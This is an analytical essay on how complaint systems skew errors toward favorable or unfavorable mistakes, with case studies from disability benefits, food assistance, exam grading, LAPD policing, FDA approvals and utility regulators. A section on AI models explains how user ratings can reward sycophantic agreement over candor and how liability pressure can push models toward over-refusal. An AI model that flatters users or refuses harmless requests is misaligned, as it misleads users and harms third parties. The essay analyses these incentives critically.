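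The share of sampled awards that the council sent back fell to 14 percent in 2014 and 11 percent in 2015. Judges may have been making better decisions, or overstretched reviewers may have been objecting less. A longer series would help, and the Social Security Administration's data catalog lists one, *AC Own Motion Percentage of Randomly Sampled Cases* (2020), with annual figures from 2010 onward. But the catalog entry has no file to download, and the series is not on the agency's *Public Data Files* page, which has annual reports on appeals up to 2025.

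An older audit shows how much the outcome depends on who makes the final decision. Starting in 1998, SSA reviewed awards that it thought were especially likely to be wrong. SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Office of Hearings and Appeals Pre-Effectuation Review Process* (2005) followed 191 awards that the Appeals Council had sent back to judges. In 94 percent of them, the council had found that the evidence did not fully support the judge's findings or actions. The judges confirmed 175 of the awards and reversed eight.

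These cases went back to the judges who had made the awards, and in 24 of them the auditors saw no sign that the judge had collected the further evidence the council wanted. The judges may have been defending their own work. The council may also have objected to gaps in the paperwork that did not affect the result, or claimants may have filled those gaps at a second hearing. The auditors did not assess whether the final decisions were right. SSA disputed the finding and said its own data showed that judges refused more than twice as many of these claims. In the 2011 random sample, judges refused or dismissed about 27 percent of the claims sent back to them.

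The 2017 audit estimated that SSA saved between $4 and $5 for every dollar it spent on random review, and that reviewing half of all awards in 2011 would have saved $1.44 billion. That calculation counts every lost award as a saving, even if the claimant was disabled. It also leaves out the harm of delay, although claimants whose cases went back in 2014 waited an average of 483 days for a final decision. By this measure, reviewing refusals would look wasteful, because each corrected mistake would cost the agency money.

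SSA used to sample refusals as well. A manual from the Social Security Administration (2006) describes staff randomly selecting unappealed awards and refusals by the last digits of the claimant's Social Security number. By 2017 the random review covered only awards. The agency told its auditor that it lacked the resources to add refusals because claimants already appealed so many of them. More than 30 years earlier, Hays had given a similar reason for leaving refusals out of the Bellmon program.

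From 2009 to 2015, another program, the Disability Case Review, took a nationally representative sample of both awards and refusals after they had taken effect. The Social Security Administration's *Annual Data for Disability Case Review of Administrative Law Judge Hearing Decisions* gives a separate "agreement rate" for each, the percentage of decisions that a preponderance of the evidence supported. This test is stricter than substantial evidence, because a preponderance can favor only one result, even in a close case.

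The review covered only 600 cases in 2015 and cost $1.7 million, according to GAO. If half of those cases were awards and reviewers agreed with 90 percent of them, the margin of error would be 3.4 percentage points, or nearly 10,000 of that year's awards. In 2016 SSA moved the review's staff to preparing its oldest cases for hearings, and as of 2019 it no longer carried out the review.

### Food assistance in the United States

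The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP) helps low-income households buy food. States run it and check a sample of about 50,000 households a year for payments that are too high or too low. According to FOX 5 New York's *USDA*, the US Department of Agriculture then rechecks about half of those cases, which makes it harder for a state to improve its score by overlooking its own mistakes.

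USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate at 10.62 percent for fiscal year 2025, or $10.1 billion. The rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. If a state pays one household $50 too much and another $50 too little, the error is $100, even though the total spent is right.

The previous year's rate was 10.93 percent, which FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP* breaks down into 9.26 percent overpaid and 1.67 percent underpaid. States overpaid more than five dollars for every dollar they underpaid. If the proportions stayed the same in 2025, overpayments came to about $8.6 billion and underpayments to about $1.5 billion. The rate combines mistakes by state officials with mistakes by households, so it does not show how many overpayments were the state's fault. USDA (2025) cautions that it does not measure fraud.

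The payment error rate also covers only households that receive benefits. A separate case and procedural error rate covers households that a state refused, suspended or cut off. The New Mexico Health Care Authority's *SNAP Performance Report* lists it alongside payment accuracy among the areas in which the federal government evaluates the state. This rate counts procedural faults, such as a defective notice, as well as wrong results, so a high rate doesn't necessarily mean that many eligible families went without benefits. It also counts cases, while the payment error rate counts dollars, so wrongful refusals can't simply be added to the underpayments.

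Congress will require states with a payment error rate of 6 percent or more to cover between 5 and 15 percent of the cost of their benefits, in most cases as early as October 2027. A state raises its rate if it accepts a household with a complicated income and miscalculates the payment, but not if it wrongly refuses that household.

### British benefits

The UK estimates also come from a sample of claims in payment. In the year to March 2026, DWP overpaid 3.2 percent of benefit spending, or £9.9 billion, and underpaid 0.4 percent, or £1.2 billion. The overpayments include fraud and mistakes by both claimants and officials, while the underpayments include only officials' mistakes, so the eight-to-one ratio between them doesn't measure how far favorable mistakes outweigh unfavorable ones. Since 2024, DWP has published the money that claimants miss through their own mistakes separately, as "unfulfilled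 eligibility".

The table puts the pieces back together, using approximate amounts.

| Cause | Claimants received too much | Claimants received too little |
|---|---|---|
| Officials' mistakes | £1.1 billion | £1.2 billion |
| Claimants' mistakes | £1.9 billion | £3.7 billion |
| Fraud | £6.8 billion | None |

Overpayments and underpayments caused by officials' mistakes are nearly equal, while claimants' own mistakes cost them about twice as much as they gain. That gap narrows if the £1.9 billion claimants gain from their mistakes rises to about £2.9 billion by including overpaid disability benefit that they could not reasonably have known to report. Total overpayments exceed underpayments only because of fraud.

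Payments obtained by fraud are also favorable mistakes, but re-reading officials' decisions would prevent few of them, because an official can apply the rules correctly to false information. To prevent fraud, the department has to check the information. The line between fraud and honest mistakes is also uncertain, because reviewers can classify an overpayment as fraud on suspicion of dishonest intent.

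The balance between overpayments and underpayments varies by benefit. In Universal Credit, 21 claims in 100 were overpaid and two were underpaid. In Disability Living Allowance, an older disability benefit, two in 100 were overpaid and seven were underpaid. Officials' mistakes in assessing these disability claims led to underpayments equal to 2.3 percent of spending and overpayments equal to 0.4 percent.

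Many people whose State Pension is too low do not know it. From 1978 to 2010, a scheme called Home Responsibilities Protection reduced the number of working years that people caring for others at home needed for a full pension. Some of the years they spent caring were never entered on their National Insurance records. These gaps now account for about 60% of the money underpaid because of errors in contribution records. A pensioner could appeal, but would first have to notice that an entry from decades ago was missing. The government has therefore been identifying people who may have lost out and inviting them to apply for a correction.

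How reviewers check awards affects which errors they find. Until 2022, they checked State Pension awards only against the department's own files, looking for officials' errors. When they began contacting pensioners and reviewing the whole claim, they found new types of error. Reviewers still don't check advances of Universal Credit, because the department does not count an advance as part of the benefit payment. Its main measure of error therefore excludes the advance requests that its machine learning model screens for fraud. The measure also excludes people who never claimed.

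### Exam grades in England

Exams show the effect of selective appeals unusually clearly because researchers have measured how consistently examiners mark scripts that nobody has complained about. Most students in England take GCSEs at 16, and many take A levels at 18. Exam boards accept requests to review a mark, usually from the student's school with the student's consent. *Background information for reviews of marking and moderation* (2025), from the national exam regulator, Ofqual, explains that a review can raise or lower the mark and that the board charges a fee if the grade stays the same. Since 2022, schools have been able to see a marked GCSE script before deciding whether to request a review.

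Schools therefore have good reasons to challenge only the grades they expect to rise. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) gives the results for that summer. (AS levels are a smaller qualification related to A levels.)

| | GCSE | AS and A level |
|---|---|---|
| Grades awarded | 5,661,970 | 864,810 |
| Grades challenged | 243,150 | 58,830 |
| Grades raised | 58,500 | 14,130 |
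| Grades lowered | 230 | 20 |

Boards raised about 290 grades for each one they lowered, but examiners do not seem to have been too harsh nearly that often. When reviewers changed the mark on an individual paper, they lowered it about 31 percent of the time.

Those reductions rarely lower anyone's grade, because schools tend to choose students who have just missed a higher one. A student one mark short of a grade 4 could lose several marks without dropping to a grade 2. About a quarter of the GCSE grades that schools challenged were grade 3s, one below the grade that many colleges and employers ask for. Grades also cannot fall when a school asks a board to review its moderation of work that teachers marked.

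Sherwood (2025), in *What Ofqual's new exam data reveals about grading errors*, notes that reviewers changed 38.8 percent of the marks they looked at and asks how many mistakes there are in the 97.1 percent that nobody reviewed. The rate among reviewed papers can't be applied to the rest, because schools had picked out the doubtful ones for review. Sherwood's warning that the 98.9 percent of grades that did not change are not necessarily right is sounder.

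A better answer comes from the boards' quality checks, which mix answers that senior examiners have already marked into ordinary examiners' work and compare the marks. Ofqual's *Marking consistency metrics* used these comparisons to estimate how likely a student is to receive the "definitive" grade, the one the senior examiners' marks would produce. For individual papers, Schools Week's *Half of English literature exam papers not given correct grade* put the probability at about 62 percent in history and above 85 percent in physics, French and Spanish. Tes reports that in every qualification Ofqual examined, students had a better than 95 percent chance of getting the definitive grade or one next to it.

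A grade can differ from the definitive one without being an error, because two experienced examiners can reasonably disagree about a history essay. A review can change a mark only if the original examiner made a marking error. As Tes points out, inconsistent marking can help a student as easily as it can hurt one, so a student who deserved a 3 may get a 4.

To see how reviews affect the average grade, suppose that 10 percent of all grades are one grade too low and another 10 percent are one grade too high. In a year with 6.5 million grades, that is about 650,000 of each. These errors cancel out, so the average grade is correct. If every change in 2025 corrected a real mistake, reviews would have fixed about 11 percent of the grades that were too low and 0.04 percent of those that were too high.

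The average would then be too high by the net number of grade steps added, divided by the number of grades:

$$\frac{73{,}650 - 255}{6{,}526{,}780} \approx 0.011.$$

(These totals count a change of two grades twice.) A shift of about one-ninetieth of a grade is too small to matter to anyone using the average. But the shift would grow if schools became better at challenging grades that are too low. If they got all of those corrected and none of the grades that are too high, the number of errors would halve, the average would be a tenth of a grade too high, and all the remaining errors would be in students' favor.

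### Which way the mistakes run

Overpayments are larger than underpayments in Universal Credit, where the amount depends on circumstances that change, such as earnings, savings or living with a partner. If a claimant's income rises and they don't report it, the old payment continues. Food assistance payments also depend on income, which may help explain why overpayments exceed underpayments there too. Underpayments are larger in the State Pension and Disability Living Allowance, where much depends on old records or on an official's assessment of someone's needs. These are only a handful of programs, but they suggest where an agency might look first. In the two British benefits where underpayments are larger, an agency that checked only for overpayments would miss most of the money involved in its errors.

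All of these figures cover people who were already receiving a benefit. Wrongful refusals are much harder to find in official statistics, and criminal courts do not routinely re-decide a random sample of acquittals.

In disability hearings in 2011, SSA's judges refused or dismissed about 347,000 cases. If more than about 6 percent of those claimants should have received benefits, they outnumbered the roughly 21,000 people whose awards would not have survived review. The agency's random sample included only awards, so it cannot show whether this happened.

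## Whether complaints push decision-makers toward leniency

The counts of mistakes in benefits and exams do not show whether complaints helped cause them. Prendergast's 2003 model predicts that complaints can cause favorable mistakes, because an official who hears only from people who were refused has a reason to refuse less often. Testing this requires an organization that changed how it handled complaints while its work stayed much the same. The Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) comes close, because it made complaints far more dangerous for its officers in 1998 and far less so at the end of 2002. An officer who leaves a suspect alone to avoid a complaint makes a favorable mistake, and the suspect will not report it.

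### Two changes in Los Angeles

*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) compared police work before and after each change. The first change followed the Rampart scandal, in which the city discovered that officers linked to an anti-gang squad had committed serious crimes. One had robbed a bank and another had stolen three kilos of cocaine from an evidence room. Courts overturned more than 100 convictions.

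From 1998, the department sent every complaint to its Internal Affairs Division, which opened a formal investigation or returned a minor case to the station commander. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 9,244 in 2000, and the department upheld about half of them. It removed an average of 13 officers a year between 1992 and 1997 and dismissed 60 in 1998. An officer could not get a promotion or transfer while a complaint was open, even a groundless one, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months. In a 1999 survey, 80 percent of officers said they feared punishment for an honest mistake.

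A backlog led to the second change. Under a reform agreement with the US Department of Justice, the LAPD had to resolve complaints within five months, and in 2002 it did so for only about half. In November the agreement's monitor warned that the delays threatened the whole reform. Five days later, the department announced that commanders could classify a complaint as "non-disciplinary", meaning the officer would face no punishment. It did not publicize the change. Upheld complaints fell from 5,105 in 2002 to 1,899 in 2005.

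Officially, commanders could not use the new category for allegations of discrimination or unauthorized force. Yet between 2007 and 2009 the department upheld none of 800 complaints of racial profiling and only 36 of 2,869 about unauthorized force.

Prendergast measured police activity mainly by arrests per reported crime. The table compares the LAPD with the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county and did not change its complaint rules.

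| | LAPD after the 1998 change | LAPD after the 2002 change | Sheriff's Department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrests per crime, all crimes | Down 40% by 2002 | Back to the 1998 level by 2006 | Within 4% of the 1998 level |
| Arrests per crime, serious crimes | Down 29% by 2002 | About half the fall reversed | Gradual decline |
| Narcotics arrests | Down 44% by 2001 | Full recovery by 2006 | A fall in 1999, then a large rise |
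| Homicides | Up 49% by 2002 | Down 35% by 2006 | No change to 2002, then up 5% on average |

Nine of the sheriff's stations are surrounded by areas the LAPD patrols, and their arrest rates did not swing either. The number of arrests that the FBI, the California Highway Patrol and other agencies made inside LAPD territory also did not swing. Within the LAPD, arrests per crime fell at 17 of 18 stations after the first change and rose at 17 of 18 after the second.

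The effect on serious crime looks smaller in a stricter comparison. Prendergast compared the two forces station by station, leaving out aggravated assault and giving every crime equal weight. The LAPD's arrest rate from 1999 to 2002 was about 12 percent lower than expected from that comparison, and the gap had reached about 20 percent by 2002.

Officers became more active in other ways once complaints mattered less. Use of force per serious crime rose by about 35 percent after 2002. Recorded street stops rose from about 587,000 in 2002 to 874,000 in 2006, a 49 percent increase, although the paper's text gives the increase as 60 to 70 percent.

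In the years between the two changes, Los Angeles officers would "drive and wave", as people there called it, passing by in their patrol cars without getting out. Many officers told an independent panel reviewing the scandal that they responded only to radio calls, so that they would never have to justify approaching someone. In a 2003 survey, more than 90 percent agreed that the threat of complaints kept officers from being proactive.

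### What else could explain the swing

A scandal can reduce arrests without any change in the rules, because officers become demoralized and the public stops cooperating. Prendergast argues that the timing rules out this explanation, since the scandal broke in 1997 and 1998 and arrests did not fall much until 2000. But the scandal peaked in 1999, so the explanation fits the timing better than Prendergast allows.

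A comparison with an earlier scandal is more persuasive. After the police beating of Rodney King in 1991 and the riots that followed the officers' acquittal, the ratio of LAPD arrests to serious crimes fell by 18 percent. It fell by 39 percent after 1998, when there were no riots. If public anger had as much effect after the Rampart scandal as after the King case, it would explain a little under half of the 39 percent fall.

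The recovery is harder to attribute to public feeling, because the public did not know that the rules had changed. The reform agreement also put new limits on officers, which should have held arrests down. However, the LAPD had a new chief, William Bratton, who presented the revised rules to the Police Commission, and Prendergast doesn't consider whether Bratton's leadership could have raised arrests on its own. If complaints had no effect, two different causes would have had to produce the fall and such a neat recovery by coincidence. Still, the 40 percent figure is an uncertain estimate of the size of the effect.

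The evidence on homicides, the most alarming part of the record, is weaker. Prendergast concludes, with a caveat, that the changes probably affected them. Before 1998, homicides had been falling faster in the LAPD's area than in the sheriff's, so the two areas were already on different trends. Homicides also rose by 17 percent in a group of neighboring cities between 1998 and 2002. At station level, the LAPD's increase appeared in only 11 of its 18 areas. Prendergast draws no conclusion about crime as a whole.

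The proposed mechanism is that killers noticed they were less likely to be caught. Arrests per homicide fell from 1.08 to 0.67, a much bigger drop than for other crimes. But that ratio also falls when homicides rise and arrests don't keep up. If homicides rose by 49 percent from their 1998 level, the number of homicide arrests fell by only about 8 percent (1.49 × 0.67 ≈ 1.00, compared with 1.08). Most of the drop in the ratio could therefore be a result of the extra killings rather than their cause.

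### Were the lost arrests worth making?

An arrest that never happens is a favorable mistake only if the officer should have made it. Some of the missing arrests in Los Angeles may have been ones that would have been bad, and others may have been ones that officers would have made through excessive force. Prendergast accepts this possibility and declines to call the 1998 rules inefficient, because people disagree about how much police force a given reduction in crime can justify.

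The rise in the use of force after 2002 is some evidence that complaints had restrained officers. It doesn't prove that officers became rougher, because a department that stops and arrests more people has more occasions to use force lawfully. Officers stopped more people in 2008 than in 2002, and each stop was nearly twice as likely to end in an arrest. Evidence also suggests that many of the arrests that returned after 2002 were sound. NBC Los Angeles' *Study LAPD Capable of Improving* reports that Harvard researchers found a rise in felony filings connected with those arrests.

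Elsewhere, closer scrutiny seems to have removed mostly low-value police work. Campbell (2025), in *What Does Federal Oversight Do to Policing and Public Safety?*, studied Seattle, where the Department of Justice began investigating the police in 2011. Officers made 24 percent fewer stops on their own initiative. Serious crime did not detectably change, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than 2 to 3 percent. Traffic and suspicious-activity stops made up 55 percent of stops before the investigation but more than 90 percent of the reduction, so officers seem to have mainly cut the discretionary stops that benefited the public least.

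A court ruling in March 2014 made complaints against Chicago police officers public. *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests* (Ba, Rim and Rivera, 2024) found that officers then made fewer arrests that ended without charges or in a not-guilty verdict. The drop was largest among officers with no complaints in the previous year and smallest among those with the most. When the police union's president later wrote to members about the ruling, most officers again shifted toward arrests that were more likely to lead to a conviction, but those with the most complaints showed signs of withdrawing from police work.

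A chapter by Rivera and Ba in Rivera's *Essays on the Economics of Policing and Crime* (2023) examines two Chicago court rulings that increased oversight and attracted almost no public attention. Reported misconduct fell after the rulings, while crime and police activity did not change. After a major scandal in the same city, stops fell and crime rose. Rozema and Schanzenbach (abstract in Invisible Institute's *Academic work citing CPDP*) found that Chicago officers behaved better after the department upheld a complaint against them, with no sign that they were avoiding work.

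*Strengthening Police Oversight* (2022), another Chicago study, found that officers who had complaints against them assigned to more active investigators made more arrests than other officers before a scandal and fewer after it.

So complaints and scrutiny do not always make police officers lenient. In Los Angeles, unlike in these cases, a complaint could hold up an officer's career for most of a year whether or not it was true, and the chance of a penalty at the end was high. Officers could protect themselves by avoiding people, since good behavior alone was not enough.

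### Suspects who complain and victims who can't

The 2021 paper explains the withdrawal with a model in which an officer can ignore a suspect, deal with the suspect properly or use excessive force. A suspect may complain about force, and the victim of the crime may complain if the officer does nothing. An officer who intends to behave properly can still end up using force, or an investigator can wrongly conclude that the officer did.

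In simplified notation, let $G$ be what the officer gains from dealing with the suspect properly, after subtracting the effort. Let $\Delta$ be the penalty for an upheld complaint, and $e$ the chance that a proper encounter turns into force or looks as if it did. Let $s$ be the chance that a suspect's complaint about force leads to the penalty, and $v$ the chance that a victim's complaint about inaction does. The officer prefers a proper encounter to doing nothing if

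$$G + v\Delta \;\ge\; e\,s\,\Delta.$$

Raising $s$ makes doing nothing more attractive, and raising $v$ makes it less so. The table illustrates both effects with an invented case, giving the officer's payoff from each choice. Suppose that $G$ is 1, the penalty is 100, $e$ is one in ten, and force is worth another 6 to the officer because it makes an arrest more likely. The reform raises $s$ from 5 to 30 percent.

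| | Ignore the suspect | Act properly | Use excessive force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reform | 0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| After it, if victims have no influence | 0 | −2 | −20 |
| After it, if $v$ is 3 percent | −3 | −2 | −20 |

Before the reform, the officer uses force. Afterward, the officer acts properly if victims' complaints also have some influence, and otherwise drives on. Suspects' complaints are useful in this example because nothing else stops the force. But if nobody can hold the officer to account for inaction, those complaints also stop legitimate police work.

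Prendergast believes that the 1998 rules raised $s$ and left $v$ near zero. Victims can complain that an officer neglected a case, but they rarely know what a proper investigation would have involved. Only about one in five serious crimes in Los Angeles led to an arrest, so victims can infer little from the absence of one. In the first quarter of 2005, the department upheld 71 complaints of neglect of duty, only nine of which concerned a failure to investigate properly. Most were about procedure, such as not putting a seat belt on someone in the back of a police car. These figures date from after the 2002 change, so they are only indirect evidence about the years when officers withdrew.

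Drug dealing and prostitution usually have no victim who will call the police, so if victims' complaints had kept officers making arrests, arrests for those crimes should have fallen much further than the rest. In one of Prendergast's comparisons, narcotics arrests fell by 40 percent and other arrests by 34 percent, and the difference was not statistically significant in station-level estimates. Prendergast reasonably takes the small gap as a sign that victims had little influence over any kind of case, but a large gap would also have been consistent with the theory, so the comparison is a weak test of it.

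Better evidence that victims are easier to discourage comes from Chicago. Between 2011 and 2014, people who complained about the police there had to travel to a single office to sign a sworn statement. If they did not, the investigation ended. In *Going the Extra Mile*, Ba (2020) used the office's move from the South Side to the Near West Side in December 2011 to study the effect of distance, since the move lengthened the journey for some people and shortened it for others. An increase in distance of one standard deviation made people 6.2 percent less likely to sign if they alleged a violation of their rights, such as excessive force or an illegal search, and 16.3 percent less likely if they alleged that the police had failed to help them.

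Ba estimated that dropping the requirement to sign would increase investigations of failure to help by about 38 percent and of rights violations by about 5 percent. A small obstacle can therefore change which mistakes a police department hears about. Ba also found that officers used force more often in non-white neighborhoods farther from the office, which supports the view that complaints restrain its use.

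Prendergast would keep suspects' complaints, but suggests making it easier to open an investigation into neglect and having the department examine unsolved cases at random to see whether officers followed them up. The random checks would work even when victims never suspect that an officer gave up on their case.

### When the visible mistake is an approval

Drug regulators face the opposite pressure. If the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a drug that turns out to be dangerous, the injured patients know what they took, and newspapers and congressional committees can ask who approved it. If the FDA delays a drug that works, the patients who die waiting and their doctors may never have heard of it. A harmful approval is therefore a mistake in the company's favor that visibly harms third parties, while a needless delay is a mistake against the company that does the most harm to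 third parties who are unaware of it.

The company does know about the delay and has reason to object. But *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay the Introduction*, an essay on a website critical of the agency, argues that companies are reluctant to challenge a regulator they depend on. It quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team reviewed a new form of insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval four months after the application, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, worrying about how a quick approval would look if anything went wrong.

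A 1962 law required companies to prove that new drugs worked. Critics pointed out that approvals of innovative drugs had fallen from an average of about 50 a year in the late 1950s to about 17 a year in the late 1960s. In a 1973 paper, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that patients had lost more from the slowdown than they had gained from the law. Chicago Booth's *Unintended Consequences* places his paper at the start of a larger body of work on the costs of regulation. But the fall in approvals can't by itself show that officials were afraid of criticism, because the law required them to demand more evidence and some of the missing drugs would not have worked.

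Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, later calculated how strict the approval standard should be by weighing the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting an effective one. The usual standard allows a 2.5 percent chance of approving a drug that does not work. They calculated that this was much too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, and that the best figure was 27.9 percent. The usual standard was too loose for prostate cancer, which is less deadly.

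If fear of visible victims explained the standard, it should be too strict for every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo found a pattern that looks more like the result of applying one conventional threshold to very different diseases. Their calculation shows that the FDA can be too cautious where patients are most desperate, but it doesn't show that criticism is the reason.

The pressure also changes when the people waiting become visible. The essay critical of the FDA concedes that AIDS patients, who were organized and vocal, made officials answer for delay. Deadlines can have a similar effect. In Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter says that investors, financial analysts and patient groups start to press their views as a review deadline approaches. This gives a reviewer who wants to avoid criticism a reason to decide quickly, and Carpenter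 worries about the quality of those decisions.

Complaints push decision-makers away from the mistakes that others can see and blame them for. These are usually harsh mistakes in benefits and policing, and often lenient ones in drug approval.

### Avoiding squawks

The economist Clare Leaver models this idea in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (2007). Her regulator wants to make good decisions but also wants a reputation for competence. The regulator must decide whether to be tough or generous toward a company, such as an electric utility whose prices may be too high. The right choice is to be tough if the company's costs are low and generous if they are high, but only the company knows its costs.

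A regulator gets an imperfect signal about the costs, and a more able regulator gets a better one. A future employer or professional colleagues judge the regulator's ability by what they can observe. The company "squawks", publicly exposing the mistake, if the regulator is wrongly tough, but keeps quiet if the regulator is wrongly generous.

Suppose that able regulators read the costs correctly 90 percent of the time and weaker ones 60 percent, that there are equal numbers of each, and that both follow their signals. After a tough decision, observers can tell whether it was right, because the company would have squawked if it were wrong. The chance that the regulator is able is then

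$$\frac{0.9}{0.9+0.6}=0.6 \ \text{ if it was right},\qquad \frac{0.1}{0.1+0.4}=0.2 \ \text{ if it was wrong}.$$

After a generous decision, observers learn nothing and put the chance that the regulator is able at 0.5. If a weaker regulator follows a signal that favors toughness, its expected reputation is $0.6\times0.6+0.4\times0.2=0.44$, which is below 0.5. For an able regulator, it is $0.9\times0.6+0.1\times0.2=0.56$. Able regulators therefore do better by being tough when their signal favors it, while weaker ones have a reason to be generous instead.

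Whether weaker regulators give in to the threat of complaints depends on how much they value a reputation for ability. A weaker regulator is right 60 percent of the time if it follows its signal and 40 percent if it doesn't. In this example, it therefore gives in only if being known for certain to be able is worth more than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of a correct decision. Even then, weaker regulators are not always generous, because if they were, a tough decision would prove ability and they would be tempted to make one.

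In Leaver's model, the bias comes from one-sided complaints. If critics exposed only wrongly generous decisions, the same reasoning would make weaker regulators too tough. If they exposed both kinds of mistake or neither, there would be no bias, though exposing neither would also leave every mistake uncorrected. Leaver's regulators would be biased even without a penalty, unlike Prendergast's officials, who respond to the risk of one.

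Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate electricity prices in the United States. A commission can open a review to cut what a utility is allowed to earn. The utility will notice the review at once, while an unnecessarily high bill costs each household only a little. If the idea is right, commissioners with short terms will worry more about their next job and avoid these reviews, especially when the utility's costs are falling and prices ought to come down. Under a rival theory, in which companies win over regulators with favors, longer terms would lead to fewer reviews because the two sides have more time to build trust.

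The data supported the first prediction. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the chance of a review where operating costs were lowest, and with no difference where they were highest. An extra year in the term was also associated with savings of about $20 a year for the average household.

The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. Cicero Institute's *Squawking & Capture*, which examines the version published in 2009, reports that the rate of reviews fell about 26 percentage points more in states that shortened their commissioners' terms than in states that kept long ones. That difference was significant only at the 10 percent level. New commissioners may also open fewer reviews because they are still learning the job. The utility that complains may be the one that can offer a commissioner work later, so it is hard to tell whether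 commissioners are lenient because they fear criticism or as a favor to the utility.

### Ratings of AI models

Training AI models on user ratings can create a similar bias, and OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update may have been an example. When a model refuses a harmless question, the user can press the thumbs-down button, but a user who gets undeserved agreement has no such reason to object.

An invented example shows how ratings can favor the worse model. Suppose 1,000 people each describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved well, and 400 of them did not. A candid model tells those 400 that they were wrong, while an agreeable model tells everyone that they were right. Of the people told they were right, 10 percent press thumbs-up and 1 percent thumbs-down. Of those told they were wrong, 4 percent press thumbs-up and 6 percent thumbs-down.

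| | Wrong answers | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candid model | 0 | 76 | 30 |
| Agreeable model | 400 | 100 | 10 |

A developer who judged the models by these ratings would choose the agreeable one. The 24 people who disliked an accurate answer from the candid model would count against it just as if they had found mistakes.

When a benefit claimant appeals, someone looks at the file, and a claimant who was rightly refused should normally lose. But a user's thumbs-down on an AI model's answer goes into the training data without anyone checking whether the answer was right. Ratings can therefore penalize every unwelcome answer, including correct ones, so they may push harder toward leniency than appeals do.

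Ratings also include the views of satisfied people, who would never appeal. A successful appeal changes the appellant's own result, whereas a rating doesn't change the conversation being rated. It may change the answers other people get after the next round of training, so the model can get worse even if everyone is happy with their own answer.

Developers can add other training signals, such as expert judgments of accuracy, and can have reviewers read a random sample of conversations. Reviewers would catch a false medical claim or flattery about a bad poem. A quarrel is harder to judge because the reviewer has only the user's side of it. The chatbot's encouragement may harm the other person, who cannot rate the response and usually does not know the conversation took place.

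AI companies face other pressures besides ratings. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions and a person is hurt, the case may reach the news and the courts, which gives the company a reason to make its models refuse more. Together, these pressures could make a model too cautious about requests that sound dangerous and too agreeable about everything else, and average ratings would not reveal either problem.

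## Whether people outside the decision can be given a way to complain

When a chatbot advises one person about a quarrel, the other person cannot rate the advice. Many favorable mistakes harm someone in a similar position. Some legal systems and companies let outsiders object to decisions about other people, and the record of those objections shows which mistakes outsiders complain about and which they don't.

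### Identifiable victims and diffuse harm

Some mistakes harm an identifiable third party. A judge gives a violent man too short a sentence, and the woman he attacked has to live near him years sooner than she should. Others cause diffuse harm, in which many people each lose a little, as taxpayers do when a benefits agency overpays someone. One mistake can do both, as when a wrongly granted patent shuts out a rival and adds a few cents to the price millions of customers pay.

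Both groups tend to stay silent, for partly different reasons.

| Obstacle | An identifiable victim | A person with a small share of a diffuse harm |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | The authority writes to the subject, so the victim may hear late or never | Nobody writes to millions of people about a decision on someone else |
| No standing | The rules often reserve appeals for the subject | Courts usually ask for a personal injury, and this one is the same as everyone else's |
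| Too small a stake | Seldom a problem when the harm is serious | Complaining costs far more than one person could recover |
| No single decision to point to | Usually there is one, such as a sentence | The harm may come from a threshold or from thousands of decisions together |

People who each have a small stake may not complain even when a complaint would benefit them as a group. Suppose that a mistake costs each of $N$ people $h$, and that a complaint costs $c$ and succeeds with probability $p$. The group gains from a complaint if $pNh > c$, but a person acting alone gains only if $ph > c$. If a bad patent costs a million customers $2 each, and a challenge costs $400,000 and has an even chance of success, the customers together can expect to save $1 million. Each customer can expect to save only $1, so none will bring the challenge alone, even if the law gives them all standing.

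### Smuha's argument about harm to society

*Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) argues that laws on AI rely too much on people defending their own rights. It distinguishes three kinds of harm, using the example of a facial recognition system that works badly on people of color. Someone the system wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Together, the people in that position suffer collective harm, the sum of their individual harms. But people the system never scans also have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls damage to that interest societal harm.

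Societal harm is therefore not quite the same as diffuse harm. Taxpayers' lost pennies add up to a definite sum of money, while a loss of equality or of trust in elections does not divide into individual shares. Smuha's three reasons why individual remedies fail apply to both:

- **The knowledge gap problem.** AI systems are opaque, so people may not notice that one has harmed them, and those who do notice may be unable to prove the cause.
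- **The threshold problem.** People know about the harm, but it is too small to justify the cost of a challenge.
- **The egocentrism problem.** People have agreed to the practice in return for something they want, and do not know or mind that it harms others.

The last of these comes closest to a favorable mistake, because the only person with a right to complain is satisfied. Someone who trades personal data for a free service may help a political campaign manipulate other voters, who never agreed to the trade. Luminate's *The Data Delusion* compares this to carbon emissions, since emissions from a neighbor's car and a distant factory affect a person more than their own do.

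Smuha adds that societal harm often appears late and comes from many organizations repeating a practice that does little damage each time. *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) agrees and points out that a system can cause such harm through its interactions with advertisers or commercial media, as well as through its size. Tech Policy Press' *Platform Enabled Structural Harms* similarly argues that finding a single wrongdoer to blame isn't enough.

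The paper models its remedies on EU environmental law. Before a public body adopted an AI system that could affect society, it would publish an assessment and let anyone comment. An agency would monitor the effects of such systems, as the European Environment Agency does for pollution. Anyone could obtain information about them. Anyone could also go to court, without having to show personal harm, if the public body had skipped the assessment or broken the law.

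Smuha concedes that individual rights can protect society too, citing the Urgenda case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights in 2019 to make the government cut emissions faster. But courts typically still require claimants to show individual harm, so this approach won't always work. It is also much harder to measure how far an algorithm has eroded the rule of law than to measure an oil spill. Smuha suggests breaking such ideas into parts that an agency can measure, as existing rule-of-law indexes do. That would help a monitoring agency more than a complainant, who would still have to show that one system had caused the change.

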